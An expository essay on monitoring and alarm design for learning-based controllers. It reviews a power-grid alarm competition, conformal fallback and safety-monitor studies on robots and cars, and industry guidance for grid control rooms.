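A controller has to send a command at every step, so keeping the last setting is also a decision. In simulations reported in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a program that took no action did not keep the grid running to the end of any of 24 monthly scenarios. A program that simulated possible actions and chose among them didn't finish any either. Acting therefore doesn't guarantee success, but doing nothing is a poor default for a grid that is losing lines.

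A program can switch to its fallback automatically. *Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this while predicting the motion of obstacles near a robot. A fast neural network predicts the next five frames of a video from the last ten. When the real frames arrive, the program calculates the prediction error. If the error exceeds a conformal threshold set at a 10% error level, the program switches to a slower physics-based model.

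That model is a port-Hamiltonian system, which describes an object through its energy:

∂x/∂t = (J − R) δH/δx + Gu

Here x is the object's state, H is its energy, J describes how energy passes between its parts, R describes how energy dissipates, and Gu is the outside influence. Engineers supply the general form of J, R and G. The program learns H from recent observations with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function and estimates the uncertainty of the fit.

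Tan and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 samples of a swinging rigid object, then filmed a 42-centimetre spring held at both ends. The errors rose far above the threshold. The researchers fitted the physics-based model, a retrained network and an ordinary Gaussian process to the first 80% of 234 frames. The physics-based model had the smallest error throughout the remaining frames.

This is one test on one spring, and the remaining frames cover only about 0.2 seconds. The program can calculate the error that triggers the alarm only after the predicted frames have arrived, and the physics-based model then needed 0.8 seconds of the new motion to learn from. Tan and colleagues treat a flagged case as having a 90% probability of being unfamiliar, but the 90% is the share of ordinary cases that raise no alarm.

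### A competition in warning a human

Marot and colleagues ran a competition in 2021, with 100 participants, to test whether programs could raise an alarm before they failed. Each program (or agent) operated part of a 118-bus test grid in 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. A week ended early if the grid could no longer supply all its consumers.

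An agent could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget" that held at most three units and recovered by 1.5 units a day. An agent that sent three alarms in quick succession therefore had to wait about 16 hours before sending another.

An alarm was valid if it came more than 10 minutes and no more than an hour before a blackout. Marot and colleagues considered 35 minutes ideal, because it gives an operator time to run a study. They print a penalty that grows in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes, but their published scores fit a squared penalty:

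score = 100 × (1 − ((L − 35)/25)²) × F

L is the warning time in minutes. F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. A week without a blackout earned 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm lost 200. This score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave valid warning of 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up did so for 4 of its 8. The table shows the best-timed alarm before each blackout.

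| Time before the blackout | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes (too early) | 0 | 1 |
| 40 or 45 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| 35 minutes (ideal) | 2 | 0 |
| 15 or 20 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| 10 minutes (too late) | 3 | 3 |

Both agents raised at least one alarm before every blackout. Most of the invalid alarms came too late, often because the grid collapsed soon after the opponent disconnected an important line. The scores imply that eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area, so an operator would have started the study in the wrong place.

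In two of the weeks, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right moment by luck, because they then ran out of budget. Marot and colleagues think the agents would otherwise have kept sending alarms.

The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it kept the grid running. That is a lot of interruptions for five useful warnings, although some of the other alarms may have concerned real dangers that the agent then averted. The winner looked four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up relied more on simple rules about overloads. It sent 0.78 alarms a day and had too little budget for another alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

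In a separate experiment, Marot and colleagues paired two alarm rules with the two programs that had failed in every monthly scenario. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and raised an alarm if any of these losses would cause a serious overload.

| Program operating the grid | Valid warnings in 24 blackouts, first rule | Valid warnings in 24 blackouts, second rule |
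|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 | 21 |
| Simulates actions and chooses one | 10 | 13 |

The second rule helped because a simulation could show that the grid would not survive a strike by the opponent, even though nobody could predict when one would come. Both rules worked less well for the program that acted. It solved many of the problems that set off alarms, so those alarms wasted the budget, and the problems it couldn't solve were harder to recognise. An alarm that works well with a simple policy may therefore miss more failures after engineers replace the policy with a better one.

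### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

A detector that flags unfamiliar cases can take up an operator's attention with cases the policy handles well. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed the strength of gravity and the pole's length and mass, many of the resulting motions were very unlike those in training, yet the network often kept the pole upright.

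Their monitor therefore predicts whether the system is about to break a safety rule. For a car that must stay at least c metres from every obstacle, it works as follows:

1. It predicts the car's next five positions from its last five, and calculates ρ̂, the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus c. A negative value means that the car will come too close.
2. It raises an alarm if ρ̂ is smaller than a safety margin C.
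3. Five steps later, it calculates the true value and adjusts C by adaptive conformal inference. The target is for ρ̂ to be too high by more than C in only 10% of steps.
4. It saves the cases with large errors. Engineers later use them to train additional predictors, and the monitor picks the one that best suits the present motion.

In one simulation, a small car drove through a corridor using 21 laser distance readings, five of which went missing. In another, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track encountered up to five.

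| Situation | Version of the monitor | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five readings missing | No margin | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Five readings missing | Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Five readings missing | Adaptive margin and additional predictors | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Up to five other vehicles | No margin | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
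| Up to five other vehicles | Adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Up to five other vehicles | Adaptive margin and additional predictors | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The adaptive margin was enough for the race car, though it caused more false alarms. It barely helped when laser readings were missing, and most of the improvement there came from predictors trained on earlier runs with the same fault. A monitor like this would probably predict closer to 56% of violations than 94% the first time such a fault occurs.

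The formal guarantee is also weaker than 90% for a short run. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, the monitor's margin is large enough, on average, in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of a run's T steps. The corridor runs lasted at most 200 steps, so the guarantee for them is just under 80% at best. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the monitor knew the car's position and all the obstacles without error, even when the controller's own readings were missing.

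The moving car's true outcome can be observed a few steps later, as could line overloads or voltages on a grid. A monitor for dynamic security would still need full simulations.

### When a policy changes its own cases

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded runs, so no car braked in response to an alarm. If a car did brake and avoid the obstacle, the run would not show whether it would otherwise have collided. A policy's actions also affect which cases it meets next, so once it starts responding to alarms, the earlier calibration data may no longer apply.

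This can happen even if the policy only sets a limit. Suppose a policy estimates the corridor's stability limit on the invented grid at about 850 MW, and operators keep flows 50 MW below it. After a year at up to 800 MW, engineers find that the policy's estimates are rarely off by more than 20 MW. They cut the margin to 20 MW, and operators start running the corridor at up to 830 MW. Because the calibration data contain no flows between 800 and 830 MW, where the errors may be larger, acting on the calibration result has broken the exchangeability it depended on.

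A controller can move further from its envelope with each action. In one week of the competition, the runner-up made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its usual topology, and the grid then blacked out. Marot and colleagues remark that the changes seemed to have no clear aim.

In November 2026, Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a repair for teams of robots. Each kind of robot has a margin r, an allowance for errors such as the difference between predicted and actual acceleration. A new margin changes how the robots move, and so changes the errors. For a single margin, the method comes down to three steps:

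1. Run a batch of missions with the current margin, r₀, and record an error score for each.
2. Choose a threshold q such that, with a chosen confidence, at least 90% of missions at the current margin have scores no larger than q.
3. Choose a new margin r that satisfies q + κ|r − r₀| ≤ r.

The sensitivity κ is the most the score can grow for each unit of change in the margin. Suppose the margin is 1.5, q is 0.9 and κ is 0.3. Ordinary calibration would cut the margin to 0.9. This method lowers it only to 1.04, because a change of 0.46 could add 0.14 to the errors. The robots then run new missions at 1.04, and the next update can go lower.

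If q is larger than the current margin and κ is 1 or more, no new margin satisfies the condition. The method then returns to a conservative margin that the engineers chose at the start.

Cherenson and Panagou simulated three kinds of mission. In one, six drones of two types shared a load, and the target was to keep errors within the margin in 90% of missions. The actual rates were 99.93% for one type and 96.11% for the other. The margin fell from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons for the first type, but only to 1.48 for the second. In another, ground vehicles and drones kept formation around obstacles. Coverage stayed above 90% with the full method. It fell below 90% in a version with κ set to zero, which leaves out the effect of the method's own updates, and fewer robots avoided collisions after that version's first update.

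The repair depends on strong assumptions. Missions must be independent and outside conditions must not change, so the method covers changes that the new margin causes but not a new topology or an altered protection setting. Engineers must know κ before each update. This could be very hard on a grid near a stability limit, where a small change in flow can change the outcome completely. The initial margin must already meet the 90% target, so somebody has to validate the fallback in another way.

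The method is also slow. Each update in the formation test used 300 missions, so if one day of grid operation counted as a mission, an update would take about ten months.

### How operators respond to frequent alarms

The competition's attention budget is an assumption about people. No human operator took part, so the results don't show whether frequent false alarms make operators slower to respond or more likely to ignore a real one. Marot and colleagues argue, plausibly, that too many alarms would damage the operator's trust. They also warn that operators of a very reliable system may stop following it closely and not know where the trouble is when they have to step in.

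Before the 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California, an operator missed a warning on a display, but there is no known evidence that earlier false alarms were the cause. A control room could measure how false alarms affect its operators by giving them different numbers of false alarms in a training simulator and recording how often and how quickly they act on the real ones.

Until such measurements exist, the competition's budget of about 550 alarms a year can serve as a rough comparison. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would stay well within that budget if it checked the grid every hour, but would exceed it if it checked every five minutes. The number of alarms alone is a poor guide to the operator's workload, because each alarm that has to be investigated also takes time.

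### Guidance for control rooms

Recent guidance for the power industry is mostly about managing AI tools and protecting them from attack. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) describes four principles from the US cybersecurity agency for AI in industrial control systems, beginning with understanding AI and considering how to use it. These principles are much more general than a required miss rate or warning time. In Europe, the ENTSO-E panel recommended in 2026 adding indicators of a weakened grid, which is relevant to early warning but concerns grid monitoring in general.

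NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards deal with cybersecurity, and HSI's *AI in the Control Room* points out that NERC did not write them with self-learning or frequently updated systems in mind. HSI, a commercial training provider, suggests that utilities decide who approves a model, how to check its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how to track updates. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post, warns that a vendor's update can change a tool's behavior without changing the configuration record that NERC's standard CIP-010 requires. This matters for the studied envelope because the utility might then keep using a threshold that engineers calibrated for the previous model.

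NERC requires a real-time assessment every half-hour, so control rooms already have one deadline, whether or not a policy abstains. If the assessment included dynamic simulations of 172 faults at 56 seconds each, a control room would need at least six processors to finish in time.
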